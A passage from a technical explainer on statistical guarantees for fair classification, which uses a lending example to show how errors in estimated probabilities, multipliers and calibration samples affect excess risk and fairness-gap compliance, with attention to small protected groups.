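|T̂_a − T_a| ≤ |λ̂ − λ| / (2p̂_a) + (λ/2) |1/p̂_a − 1/p_a|

The error from estimating group shares is usually small. If a sample of 1,000 applicants contains 90 people from group 0 instead of the expected 100, and the lender has the right multiplier, group 0's threshold is 0.30 instead of 0.32. This error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and the error in estimated class probabilities generally shrinks no faster.

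The multiplier part is harder to control because errors in other estimates also affect λ̂. The lender chooses λ̂ so that its estimated rule has the right gap, so errors in the class probabilities shift λ̂ even in an infinitely large sample. In a finite sample, the measured gap also differs from the true one. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in the measured gap changes λ̂ by 0.00144, which moves group 0's threshold by 0.0072 and group 1's by 0.0008.

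How far λ̂ moves depends on how steeply the gap falls as the multiplier rises. Suppose that moving the multiplier by z changes the gap by an amount proportional to |z|^γ. A sampling error of order 1/√n in the gap then becomes an error of order n^(−1/(2γ)) in the multiplier. A large margin exponent is therefore a mixed blessing, because it reduces the number of wrong decisions but makes the right threshold harder to find. Zeng and colleagues combine these pieces into a bound on the average fairness-aware excess risk, up to a constant:

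(ε_η + n^(−1/(2γ)))^(1+γ)

In this bound, ε_η is the typical size of the largest error in the estimated probabilities. When γ = 1, error in the estimated multiplier alone adds a loss of order 1/n. As γ grows, this rate slows toward 1/√n.

The multiplier's contribution disappears when the gap jumps past δ at the right multiplier. For the lender with three credit grades, the gap jumps past zero at λ = 0.04, so an error of a few points in the measured gap does not change the multiplier. The difficulty is then recognizing ties. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues treats estimates as tied if they are within a small distance, called the offset, of the threshold. The offset does not change the rate if it is no larger than the order of the probability errors.

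They also ran a simulation with two equally large groups, two features and δ = 0. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the fairness-aware excess risk was 0.041 with 100 training records, 0.010 with 800 and 0.002 with 12,800. It fell about twentyfold over that range, while the theory guarantees a decline in proportion to 1/√n for this design, or about elevenfold.

### When the penalty is fixed in advance

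A lender that follows Menon and Williamson's penalized approach chooses the trade-off parameter itself, so it has no multiplier to estimate. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) supplied the statistical analysis that Menon and Williamson had left open, in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*. They measure a classifier by its regret, which is its shortfall on the penalized objective. With matching costs, regret equals the fairness-aware excess risk up to a constant factor.

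The first result is consistency, meaning that the regret converges to zero in probability as the sample grows. The estimated class probabilities have to converge to the true ones only on average, and nobody may be exactly on the decision boundary. Under these two conditions, the approval rates among repayers, among defaulters and among each group's repayers all converge. The objective is a continuous function of those rates, so it converges too. For group-blind equal opportunity, the result also assumes that the densities of the features are bounded above and away from zero.

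For a finite sample they give a geometric argument, again for group-blind equal opportunity. The lender now needs two probabilities for each applicant: the chance of repaying, and the chance of belonging to group 1 given that the applicant repays. These are the coordinates of a point in a plane, where the optimal rule's boundary is a hyperbola. If both estimates are within ε of the truth, the estimated point lies in a square with side 2ε centered on the true one. If that square does not touch the hyperbola, both points are on the same side of it and the lender makes the right decision. Wrong decisions are therefore possible only for applicants whose squares meet the hyperbola and for those with at least one estimate off by more than ε. B denotes the combined share of applicants in these two sets.

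If the lender knows the group, the second probability is either 0 or 1, so the points lie on two vertical lines. The hyperbola crosses each line at that group's threshold, and each square shrinks to an interval around the class probability.

The resulting regret bound is proportional to B times the largest of 1/(1 − π), 1/p_{1,1} and 1/p_{1,0}, where π is the share of repayers in the population. It therefore grows as either group's share of the repayers shrinks. In the running example p_{1,0} = 0.04, so this factor is 25. Khurana and colleagues count each error as one half. On that scale, a B of 1% gives a bound of at least 0.29 after the remaining constants are included. The fair optimal rule's entire error rate is about 0.15 on the same scale, so the bound has no practical value here.

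Part of this growth arises because the proof multiplies the largest possible change in any approval rate by the largest weight that the objective puts on any rate. The approval rate among group 0's repayers can change by 25B, but the objective in the paper weights that rate by group 0's share of the repayers. Multiplying each rate's change by its own weight would cancel the small share. A penalty on the plain difference between the two approval rates has no such weight, so the growth would remain.

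The bound also gives every wrong decision the same weight, even though those near the boundary add little loss. It therefore shrinks like ε^γ, rather than like ε^(1+γ) as in the earlier argument. With γ = 1, halving the errors halves this bound, while the true loss falls by a factor of four.

None of these results concerns a particular δ, so a lender with a fixed penalty can have very small regret and still miss its target gap by several points, as the lender in the opening example did.

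### The same error with a refitted multiplier

The earlier lender, whose estimates for group 0 are all 0.05 too high, now chooses λ so that its estimated rule accepts equal shares of both groups (the next section explains how to do this with data). The gap condition now gives λ̂ = 0.027 and thresholds of 0.515 and 0.365. Because the lender overstates every probability in group 0 by 0.05, that group's threshold of 0.365 admits everyone whose true probability is above 0.315.

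Both thresholds are effectively 0.005 too low, and the lender accepts 60.6% of each group. Per 10,000 applicants, it approves about 56 more people in group 1 than the fair optimal rule, which prevents 1.97 errors, and about six more in group 0, which adds 2.28. The excess risk is therefore 0.31 errors per 10,000 applicants, or about 0.00003. With the fixed multiplier it was 0.0026, more than eighty times as much.

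The savings and the additional errors almost cancel because, at the fair optimal rule's thresholds, changing the gap by one unit changes the risk by the same amount, λ, in both groups. A lender that lowers both thresholds slightly while keeping the gap at zero therefore gains in one group almost exactly what it loses in the other. The rate changes a little as the thresholds move, which leaves a loss proportional to the square of the movement. The identity gives the same answer. When the gap is δ, the term λ(gap − δ) vanishes and only the fairness-aware excess risk remains, which is quadratic in the errors when γ = 1. Halving the overestimate for group 0 from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the loss to a quarter with a refitted multiplier, but only to 0.0012, a little less than half, with the fixed multiplier.

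Refitting also reduces the fairness-aware excess risk from 0.00031 to 0.00003. It removes the 0.00028 that the lender incurred because its rule had the wrong gap. The general bound instead rises from 0.0125 to about 0.045, because it adds the threshold error of 0.045 in group 0 to the probability error of 0.05, even though the two errors nearly cancel.

How much refitting helps depends on which estimates are wrong. Suppose instead that the lender estimates group 0 perfectly and overstates every probability in group 1 by 0.05. With the fixed multiplier, the lender makes about six extra errors per 10,000 and has a gap of 6.25 points. Refitting closes the gap, but mostly by lowering the threshold in group 0, the smaller group, from 0.32 to 0.275. The effective threshold in group 1 stays far too low, at 0.475, and the extra errors rise to about 25. If the estimates for both groups are 0.05 too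 high, the lender makes about 31 extra errors, but the gap remains zero, so refitting has nothing to correct. Because the loss is second order, it shrinks quickly as the estimates improve, but it can still be large when they are poor.

### A bound for a lender that must comply

A real lender measures the gap on a finite sample. Hou and Zhang bound the ordinary excess risk of a classifier that meets the constraint with high probability. Their procedure starts from any estimates of the class probabilities and refits the multiplier on a separate calibration sample. To be safe, it aims for a measured gap below δ by a margin ε_cal, a high-probability limit on the difference between the measured and true gaps for every possible multiplier at once. With the same high probability, and up to a constant,

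R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ |λ| ε_cal + ε_η^(1+γ) + (|λ| ε_φ)^(1+γ)

The term |λ|ε_cal is first order in ε_cal. It arises because the lender leaves some of the allowed gap unused to be safe, and each unit of unused gap raises the error rate by about |λ|. Suppose δ = 0.05 and ε_cal = 0.01 in the running example, and the lender knows everything else. It aims for a measured gap of 0.04, so the true gap is between 0.03 and 0.05. If the true gap is 0.03, the lender makes about six more errors per 10,000 than the fair optimal rule. Nearly all of these come from the unused gap of 0.02 multiplied by λ = 0.0288. Since ε_cal shrinks like 1/√n in the size of the calibration sample, the lender needs four times as much calibration data to halve this term.

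The term ε_η^(1+γ) is the classical loss from errors in the class probabilities. The last term comes from errors in the weight w, whose maximum size is ε_φ. The rule compares 2η − 1 with λw, so an error in the weight shifts the threshold in proportion to λ. For a group-aware lender under demographic parity, the only unknowns in the weight are the group shares, so this shift is the group-share part of the threshold error. Under equal opportunity, the weight also contains the class probability.

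Error in the multiplier does not add a separate term to the excess risk. Raising the multiplier from λ to λ̂ narrows the fairness gap further and increases risk by at most λ̂ per unit of gap closed. As long as λ̂ is at most a constant multiple of λ, the part of this increase that comes from sampling is of the same order as the risk added by enforcing the constraint cautiously.

The theorem needs several conditions:

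- **Margin.** Few applicants may be close to the fair optimal rule's boundary, in the sense of the exponent γ.
- **No ties in the estimates.** For no value of the multiplier may a positive share of applicants be exactly on the estimated boundary. A small random perturbation of the estimates can ensure this when the features are continuous.
- **A gap that responds to the multiplier.** If moving the multiplier by z changes the gap by some amount, moving it by 4z may change it by at most a constant times as much. This rules out a gap that stays flat near the right multiplier and then suddenly falls, which would leave the calibration sample with little information about λ.
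- **No runaway multiplier.** Increasing λ by some fixed proportion must increase the total reduction in the gap by a fixed proportion too. A slightly stricter target then needs only a moderately larger multiplier. In the running example the reduction is proportional to λ, so this condition and the previous one both hold.
- **An allowed gap that the data can resolve.** For a group-aware lender, δ must be at least 2ε_cal. Exact parity is therefore outside the theorem.
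- **A clear case.** The gap of the unconstrained rule, minus δ, must be either clearly negative or clearly positive compared with the estimation errors.

The last condition excludes lenders who cannot tell from their data whether the constraint binds. If the unconstrained gap is 25 points and δ is 24, a modest sampling error could make the correction look unnecessary, or larger than it should be. In the running example this would matter little, because λ is only about 0.0014 and a small unneeded correction adds very few errors. The exclusion may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to the danger to such a lender. When the constraint is clearly slack, λ is zero and only the classical term remains.

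Accuracy depends more on the estimates than compliance does. Hou and Zhang's fairness guarantee holds however poor the initial estimates are, provided the no-ties condition holds and δ is above a minimum. Their accuracy bound depends on ε_η, the largest error for any applicant, which a lender that buys a score from a vendor will rarely know. For equal opportunity, they get explicit rates by assuming that the class probability is a smooth function of d features, with β measuring the smoothness. The probability term then shrinks like ñ^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)), up to logarithms, where ñ is the size of the training sample. With two features, β = 2 and γ = 1, the exponent is −2/3. The excess risk from caution shrinks with exponent −1/2, so it is larger than the probability term when the samples are large and similar in size. With enough additional features or rough enough probabilities, the order reverses.

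Hou and Zhang object to fairness-aware excess risk because it is always smaller than theirs and may understate how hard fair classification is. They are right that it is smaller for classifiers that satisfy the constraint. The cautious lender with a true gap of 0.03 makes six extra errors per 10,000, but its fairness-aware excess risk is only 0.3 errors per 10,000 because the correction credits it for the unused allowance. A lender that must comply has no use for that credit. For a classifier whose gap is above δ, ordinary excess risk is the smaller measure, as the opening example showed. Fairness-aware excess risk is better for judging the estimates, while ordinary excess risk is better for judging how many extra errors a lender makes when it stays within the limit.

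### The same structure when the features are curves

Some records are curves, such as an applicant's account balance over a year. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for this case, with different inputs. Class probabilities are hard to compute directly for curves, so the paper uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical a curve is of repayers than of defaulters in the same group. It models the curves as Gaussian processes (random curves whose values at any set of times are jointly normal) and assumes that repayers and defaulters in a group differ only in their average curve.

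Three errors enter their theorem: ε_π in the shares of the population with each combination of group and label, ε_r in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and ε_D in the measured gap, again over all multipliers. The fairness-aware excess risk is at most of order

(ε_π + ε_r + ε_λ)²

where ε_λ is the error in the multiplier. If the constraint is slack, ε_λ is zero. If it binds, ε_λ is at most of order ε_D^κ, where κ is larger when the gap falls more steeply near the right multiplier. Hu and colleagues write κ as γ, but it measures the steepness of the gap and not the margin. For a gap that falls in a straight line, κ = 1 and the multiplier's error is proportional to the gap's. The power of two is what a margin exponent of 1 would give, and the Gaussian model supplies that exponent, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is normally distributed and so does not pile up at the threshold.

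For ordinary excess risk, they add |λ| times the error in the gap, which is of order 1/√n for a calibration sample of size n. They bound the absolute value of the excess risk because their basic algorithm aims for a measured gap of δ without a safety margin, so the true gap may be above or below δ. As in Hou and Zhang's bound, errors in the gap have a first-order effect and the other errors have a higher-order one. Under equal opportunity, fitting the multiplier adds, up to logarithms, a term of order 1/n to the fairness-aware excess risk and one of order |λ|/√n to the ordinary excess risk.

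For the common fairness measures, ε_D is of the order of ε_π + ε_r + 1/√n, so a poor estimate of the likelihood ratio also leads to a poor estimate of the multiplier. ε_r involves a trade-off because the lender can describe each curve only by a finite number of components. Keeping more components preserves more of the difference between repayers and defaulters but leaves more quantities to estimate.

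Hu and colleagues also exclude borderline cases, but only those where the unconstrained gap is just inside the allowed range. In these cases the true multiplier is zero, but a small sampling error would produce a positive one. Hou and Zhang exclude cases just outside the range as well. The Gaussian assumption allows this more precise result but makes it less general, since account balances with sudden jumps or long periods at zero would not satisfy the assumption.

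## How does estimation error break the constraint?

Suppose the lender in the running example knows every class probability and wants equal acceptance rates, but estimates group 0's share of applicants as 8% when it is 10%. A two-point error is typical for a random sample of 225 applicants. Both threshold formulas divide the multiplier λ by a group share, so the error moves both thresholds. The table compares a lender that keeps λ at its correct value with one that refits it.

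| | Fair optimal rule | Wrong share, λ fixed | Wrong share, λ refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 0.0294 |
| Threshold, group 1 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| Threshold, group 0 | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.316 |
| Acceptance rates, groups 1 and 0 | 60% and 60% | 60.1% and 65.6% | 60.5% and 60.5% |
| Gap | 0 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Errors per 10,000 added to the unconstrained rule | 45.0 | 67.6 | 45.2 |

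With the fixed multiplier, the lender approves too many people in group 0 and misses parity by almost six points. Refitting restores parity, as it did in the earlier example with wrong group shares, and here it leaves only 0.2 extra errors per 10,000.

The last column assumes that the lender can measure acceptance rates exactly, but in practice it estimates them from a calibration sample. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, about 100 are from group 0, and the measured gap has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Refitting sets the measured gap to zero, so the true gap is typically about as large as the standard error. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error is 1.6 points.

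A small calibration sample can therefore cause as large a violation as the error it was meant to correct. If the lender knew the right λ and estimated only the group shares from 1,000 applicants, the standard error of its gap would be just 2.1 points. But a lender cannot know the right λ in advance, and a fixed multiplier does not correct errors in the class probabilities. The lender from the previous section whose estimates for group 0 were off by 0.05 had a gap of 6.25 points however many applicants it observed.

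### Calibrating without labels

The lender can measure a demographic parity gap just by counting approvals, without knowing who repaid. Once it has estimated the class probabilities, each value of λ gives a rule that it can apply to any applicant whose features and group it knows. It applies the rule to the calibration sample, compares the two groups' approval rates and adjusts λ. The count is right even if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

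The estimates matter little for parity, even when they are exactly backwards. Suppose the lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as their chance of defaulting. After refitting, the lender accepts the 40% of each group least likely to repay, so the gap is zero but the error rate is 70.8%.

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) proves this separation for decisions with any fixed number of classes, such as one- to five-star ratings of job candidates. The constraint is that the shares of the two groups receiving any given class may differ by at most δ. The optimal rule multiplies the probability of each class by the group's share of the population, then adds a class-specific amount in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other. The candidate gets the class with the highest score. With two classes, this rule is the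 familiar pair of thresholds.

The procedure uses labeled data to estimate the class probabilities. It then fits the class-specific amounts on a separate unlabeled sample of N people by minimizing a convex function like the one that characterized λ earlier. It also adds a random number, at most 0.00001 in the implementation, to each estimated probability. Without these random numbers, many people could have identical scores, as they do when a decision tree puts them in the same leaf, and a small change in a multiplier would change all their predictions at once.

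With f̂ as the fitted rule and "gap" as the largest absolute difference over the classes, Denis and colleagues prove that

E[gap(f̂)] ≤ δ + C/√N

The constant C depends only on the number of classes and the smaller group share. The bound holds for any estimates of the class probabilities, including the backwards ones above, and doesn't depend on the size of the labeled sample. The quality of the estimates affects only the separate bound on lost accuracy.

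The bound has the same structure when the output is a number. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) requires a prescribed share of each group's predictions to be below each of a few cutoffs. Up to a constant, the expected violation is at most 1/√N + K²/N, where N is the size of the calibration sample and K is the number of values a prediction can take. Again, the bound doesn't depend on the quality of the original regression. The second term comes from ties, and it means that a finer grid of values needs more calibration data. With K = 100, K²/N is 1 when N is 10,000 and falls to 0.01 only when N reaches a million.

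These guarantees require the calibration sample to come from the population the lender will serve. Unlabeled data help because the lender can include recent applicants and people it refused, whose repayment it will never observe. The theory also requires the calibration sample to be separate from the training data. A flexible model partly memorizes its training labels, so it can give its training records more extreme estimates than it gives new applicants, which can make approval rates on those records misleading. Denis and colleagues report that splitting the data is important for reaching the intended gap. Chzhen and colleagues used the same records for training and calibration in their experiments because their data sets were small, and they acknowledge that their theory does not directly justify this.

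### Equal opportunity depends on the probabilities

An unlabeled sample does not show who the repayers are, so under equal opportunity the lender has to use the estimated probabilities, counting an applicant with class probability 0.7 as seven tenths of a repayer. With the true probabilities this is exact:

P(f = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = E[η_a(X) f(X, a) | A = a] / E[η_a(X) | A = a]

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group 0 and approves everyone whose true class probability is above 0.32. On average, 400 would repay, and 336 of those get loans, so the true positive rate (the approval rate among repayers) is 0.84. If the lender's estimates are all 0.05 too high but it approves the same people, it calculates that there are 450 repayers and that it has approved 366 of them, a rate of 0.813. This rate is too low because the overestimate adds proportionally more to people with a low chance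 of repaying, most of whom the lender refused.

More unlabeled data cannot correct this. Suppose the lender has an infinitely large calibration sample and refits λ for exact equal opportunity, using these estimates for group 0 and correct ones for group 1. It gets λ ≈ 0.020 and calculates a true positive rate of 77.1% for both groups. The actual rate in group 0 is 79.9%, so the actual gap is −2.7 points while the measured gap is zero.

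Chzhen and colleagues use this weighted count in their procedure for exact equal opportunity, which has four steps:

1. Estimate the class probabilities from n labeled records.
2. On N unlabeled records, estimate p_{1,a} by multiplying the average estimated probability in group a by that group's share of the sample.
3. For each multiplier between −2 and 2, apply the resulting thresholds and calculate each group's true positive rate from the formula above, with estimates in place of the true probabilities and sample averages in place of expectations.
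4. Choose the multiplier that makes the absolute difference between the two calculated rates as small as possible.

The last step minimizes the difference because a finite sample may have no multiplier that makes it exactly zero.

The proof separates the two sources of error by introducing an intermediate classifier. This classifier uses the estimated probabilities, but its multiplier is computed from the true distribution of features and groups, as if the calibration sample were infinite. The lender with the −2.7 point gap is an example. The first stage of the proof compares this classifier with the fair optimal rule. The two differ only in their class probabilities, and the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities bounds the excess risk.

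The second stage compares the intermediate classifier with the one the lender builds. Both use the same estimated probabilities, so the proof can treat the labeled data as fixed and only the calibration sample as random. The lender chooses the multiplier after seeing that sample, so the proof bounds the largest error in the sample averages over all multipliers, rather than the error at a single one, and shows that this bound vanishes as N grows.

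For fairness, the proof first shows that the expected true gap is at most the expected measured gap plus a term that vanishes. It then shows that the measured gap vanishes too. Ties matter in this second step. If no two applicants have the same estimate, they cross the threshold one at a time as the multiplier changes, so the lender can bring the calculated rates close together.

This proves the consistency result from the first section, that the procedure becomes fair and optimal as both samples grow. Besides the assumptions on the true probabilities described earlier, the theorem has three conditions:

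- The estimated probabilities must converge to the true ones on average.
- The estimates must have no ties, which the lender can ensure with a small perturbation that shrinks as the samples grow.
- The average estimate in each group may approach zero only more slowly than 1/√N, because the calculated true positive rate divides by it.

The first condition is the demanding one. The result for demographic parity does not require it, since that constraint holds in the limit even if the estimates never improve.

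Consistency alone doesn't tell a lender how large a sample it needs. A version of the procedure that raises every estimate below N^(−1/4) to that value has an explicit rate. Up to a constant, its expected gap is at most the sum over the two groups of

E[ |η̂_a(X) − η_a(X)| | A = a ] / P(Y = 1 | A = a) + (p_a N)^(−1/4)

Adding unlabeled records does not remove the first term. The second term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as much data. With 10,000 applicants in the running example, it is 0.18 for group 0 before multiplying by the constant. This slow rate probably comes from the proof, which allows for an average estimate close to zero. In the running example, the average in group 0 is about 0.4, and sampling error in the calculated rate shrinks like 1/√N.

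A lender with labels in its calibration sample can avoid the first term by counting approvals among the people who actually repaid. Errors in the estimated probabilities then no longer distort the measured gap, but the sample is much smaller. Of 10,000 applicants in the running example, only about 400 are repayers from group 0, and the lender observes repayment only for applicants it lent to.

### Offsets for tied applicants

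Many applicants may share the same true probability, as with the lender that sorts people into three credit grades. For that lender, exact parity meant approving one in six people in the bottom grade of group 0. These people all have a true probability of 0.3, exactly the group's threshold, but estimates built from data might range from 0.28 to 0.32. If the lender simply compared these estimates with the threshold, who gets a loan in that grade would depend on estimation error.

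Zeng and colleagues address this in FairBayes-DDP+, their plug-in method for demographic parity. The algorithm first checks whether the gap jumps at the chosen multiplier by finding the multipliers for the allowed gap δ and for targets slightly above and below it. If the gap changes smoothly, the three multipliers clearly differ. If it jumps, at least one of the shifted targets gives almost the same multiplier as δ. The algorithm then uses that target's multiplier, which sampling noise hardly affects.

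The algorithm then allows for error in the estimated probabilities by treating everyone within the offset of their group's threshold as tied. With an offset of 0.03, the whole bottom grade in group 0 is tied. The algorithm divides the group's remaining shortfall in acceptance rate by the share of the group that is tied, which gives the required one in six.

An offset smaller than the error in the estimated probabilities would put some tied applicants outside the band, and the estimated approval probability might not converge to the right value. A larger offset makes breaking the constraint less likely but lowers accuracy, because the lender makes random decisions about people whose probabilities are not tied. The offset therefore has to shrink as the sample grows while staying larger than that error.

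Denis and colleagues add random noise, which works much like a lottery by putting people with identical estimates in random order. The refitted threshold then admits the required share. With a separate calibration sample, this is enough for parity, because the lender counts approvals correctly however people are ordered. FairBayes-DDP+ uses the same n records to estimate the probabilities and set the thresholds, so this argument does not apply to it.

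For FairBayes-DDP+, Zeng and colleagues prove that for any tolerated failure probability ξ there are constants C and n₀ such that, with suitable offsets and at least n₀ records,

P( |gap(f̂)| > δ + C/√n ) ≤ ξ

The result is stated without numerical values for C or n₀. The accompanying explicit probability bound also covers only violations larger than a multiple of the offset raised to the power γ. At γ = 1, this threshold is larger than 1/√n, because the offset must exceed the estimation error of a nonparametric method. The bound alone therefore supports only a slower rate than the one stated.

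Their simulation is consistent with a decline somewhat slower than 1/√n. With the offset δ set to 0, the average gap was 6.6 percentage points with 100 training records, 2.7 with 800 and 1.0 with 12,800. The gap shrank by a factor of between six and seven over that range, whereas a 1/√n rate would have shrunk it by a factor of about eleven. Larger offsets made the gap shrink faster and the fairness-aware excess risk shrink more slowly, as the theory predicts.

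### Meeting the limit on average or almost always

In the same simulation, Zeng and colleagues also trained classifiers on 12,800 records with an allowed gap of 0.10. Over 1,000 repetitions, the gap averaged 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.013. A lender is responsible for the gap of the one classifier it trains, so meeting the target on average is not enough. If the gaps were spread symmetrically around the average, about half of the classifiers broke the constraint.

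Under a bound on the expected gap, such as the one for several classes, an individual classifier's true gap can still exceed δ. Even the average gap can exceed δ by up to C/√N. A single lender needs the stricter kind of guarantee that Hou and Zhang require, which limits the probability that the true gap exceeds δ.

In the running example with demographic parity, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 calibration applicants, a lender that aims for a measured gap of exactly 0.05 will have a true gap above 0.05 about half the time, and above 0.077 about one time in twenty. To be roughly 95% sure of complying, it should aim for a measured gap of 0.023. This adds about eight errors per 10,000 applicants.

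Denis and colleagues also give a high-probability result. For two classes and 95% confidence, their formula puts the true gap within 28.8/√m of δ, where m is the number of calibration applicants in the smaller group, unless the estimated rule already had a smaller gap and needed no correction. Guaranteeing a true gap within 0.05 of δ would require about 330,000 applicants from that group. Even then, the gap may be above δ, because the method targets δ without a safety margin. They point out that once δ is smaller than the sampling error, reducing δ further does not improve the guarantee.

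### A safety margin that covers every multiplier

Hou and Zhang use the safety margin ε_cal from the previous section. The lender first applies a threshold of one half and sees which group has the higher approval rate on the calibration sample. It then increases the size of the multiplier until the measured gap is at most δ − ε_cal. For equal opportunity, the calibration sample has labels, so the lender measures the gap using actual repayers instead of its estimated probabilities.

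The lender searches for a multiplier λ whose measured gap is small, and it may be small only by chance, so the margin has to hold at every possible λ. Such a margin exists because changing λ moves the decision boundary in only one way, so the family of possible rules is simple even if a large neural network produced the estimates.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, the true gap is then at most δ, under the conditions given earlier (δ ≥ 2ε_cal for a group-aware lender, and no ties in the estimates). For equal opportunity, each group adds the following amount to the margin, where n is the number of its repayers in the calibration sample:

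72 √(2 log(4e²)/n) + √(log(4/ξ)/(2n))

The first part is about 187/√n, while the second is only 1.48/√n at 95% confidence. Reducing the first part to 0.05 would require about 14 million repayers from the group in the calibration sample. In the running example, repayers from group 0 are 4% of applicants, so the lender would need about 350 million applicants. With 400 repayers from that group, the first part is 9.4, although no gap can be larger than 1.

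The guarantee is therefore correct but unusable with these constants. Hou and Zhang say their point is that the margin is of order 1/√n and holds for every distribution, and that they did not look for the tightest one.

A group-aware lender can use a much smaller margin. Its rule in each group is a single threshold on a score, so it only needs to know how far the measured share of people above any threshold can be from the true share. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Charpentier and colleagues use for a similar purpose in regression, bounds this difference for all thresholds at once. With half of the failure probability allowed to each group, the bound is exactly the second part of the formula, so the lender can drop the first. A group's contribution of 0.05 then requires about 880 repayers from that group instead of 14 million. For δ = 0.10 in the running example, the required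 calibration sample falls from roughly 580 million applicants to about 35,000.

### What happened in simulations

Hou and Zhang tested their method under equal opportunity on simulated data with five features. In each of 100 runs they used 1,000 records for training and another 1,000 for calibration, and measured the gap and the error rate on 5,000 more. They set the confidence level at 95%. Every method started with the same estimates from a logistic regression model that suited the data.

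The comparison included the fair plug-in rule from Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's paper on linear disparity constraints, which is a different method from FairBayes-DDP+. For group-blind decisions only, it also included modification with bias scores, which counts approvals directly but has no safety margin. The table shows the smallest and largest of the five target gaps.

| Setting and method | Target δ | Average gap | 95th percentile of the gap | Error rate |
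|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, safety margin | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.183 |
| Group-aware, fair plug-in rule | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Group-aware, safety margin | 0.20 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Group-aware, fair plug-in rule | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.329 | 0.167 |
| Group-blind, safety margin | 0.08 | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.312 |
| Group-blind, fair plug-in rule | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.202 | 0.272 |
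| Group-blind, bias scores | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.278 |
| Group-blind, safety margin | 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Group-blind, fair plug-in rule | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Group-blind, bias scores | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.224 |

If a method complies in 95% of runs, the 95th percentile of its gap is no higher than the target. The method with the safety margin came close to meeting this standard at every target. In the group-blind case with a target of 0.08, its 95th percentile was 0.091, compared with 0.202 for the fair plug-in rule. This extra reliability came with a higher error rate, 0.312 compared with 0.272 for the plug-in rule, an increase of four percentage points. In the group-aware case, the increase was less than half a percentage point.

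The experiment does not test the theorem, because Hou and Zhang replaced the theorem's margin, which they say may be too conservative in practice, with a smaller one. The smaller margin is √(log(1/ξ)/n), where n is now the number of people with label 1 in the whole calibration sample. It was about 0.07, while the theorem's formula gives about 26 for samples of this size. Even the sharper inequality for group-aware rules would give about 0.2. The results therefore show that a modest margin can work well in this setting, but not that it will work for every distribution. All three margins are approximate because the printed proportions of the four group-label combinations add up to 1.09 instead of 1.

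The 95th percentile exceeded the target in two of the five group-blind cases and one of the five group-aware cases, by about one percentage point each time. These small violations are hard to interpret because the gap measured on 5,000 test records has a standard error of up to about two points, and 100 runs give only a rough estimate of a 95th percentile. On real census records, though, the 95th percentile exceeded the target at every level tested, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points.

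The fair plug-in rule has two disadvantages in this comparison. It has no safety margin, and it calculates the gap from the estimated probabilities and group shares instead of counting approvals among people with label 1. Hou and Zhang attribute its wider range of gaps to the second disadvantage, which causes the same kind of error that turned 0.84 into 0.813 in the running example. The results for bias scores help separate the two effects. That method counts approvals, and its average gap was close to the target of 0.08, but the 95th percentile of its gaps was still almost twice that. Direct counting seems to remove much of the bias, but a safety margin is still needed to protect against an unlucky sample.

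Comparing methods at the same target also overstates how much accuracy is lost by using the safety margin. A lender who wants the gap to stay below about 0.20 in 95% of cases could use the margin with a target of 0.20, or the fair plug-in rule with a target of 0.08. In the group-blind simulation, the error rate was 25.3% with the margin and 27.2% with the fair plug-in rule. The method with the margin was more accurate at the same reliability because its gap varied less from one sample to the next.

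## Why do small protected groups matter so much?

The error rate counts people, while the fairness constraint compares groups. If R_a(f) is the error rate within group a, the overall error rate is

R(f) = p_1 R_1(f) + p_0 R_0(f)

so decisions about a group that makes up 1% of applicants can change it by at most one percentage point. The gap has no such weights, and each group's acceptance rate counts in full however few people are behind it.

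Suppose group 0 in the running example is 1% of applicants and everything else stays the same. Under exact demographic parity, the fair optimal rule accepts 62% of each group and has an error rate of 28.80%. A lender whose model is so poor for group 0 that it refuses everyone in that group has an error rate of 28.86% and a 62-point gap in acceptance rates. Overall accuracy differs by only 0.06 points, so checking it alone would reveal almost nothing wrong.

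The same asymmetry holds with more groups and more classes. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) gives a formula for the lowest error rate of a fair classifier, in which each group's term is weighted by the group's share of the population. The constraint, however, limits the largest difference between any two groups, whatever their sizes.

### Estimating probabilities from few records

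A lender that fits a separate model for each group has only n_a records to estimate the class probabilities for group a. If those probabilities vary smoothly with the features, the estimation error shrinks like n_a^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With β = 2 and two features, the rate is n_a^(−1/3). If group 0 makes up 10% of 10,000 training records, it has 1,000 records and group 1 has 9,000, so the error for group 0 is about twice as large. If group 0 makes up 1%, its error is almost five times as large.

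A small group's larger estimation error does limited harm to overall accuracy because the group has few members. With a margin exponent of 1, the loss per person grows with the square of the estimation error. If group 0's share falls from 10% to 1%, its estimation error grows by a factor of 2.2 and its loss per member by a factor of 4.6. The group has only a tenth as many members, so its contribution to the overall loss falls by about half, even though its members get much worse decisions.

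The gap is not reduced in the same way. Under equal opportunity with an unlabeled calibration sample, errors in group 0's probabilities distort its calculated approval rate among repayers, and this distortion grows by the full factor of 2.2. Under demographic parity, a separate calibration sample keeps these errors from affecting the gap, but the lender still has to measure the approval rates.

### Measuring the gap

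If both groups have the same acceptance rate q, and the sample contains n_1 and n_0 people from them, the standard error of the measured gap is

√( q(1 − q)/n_1 + q(1 − q)/n_0 )

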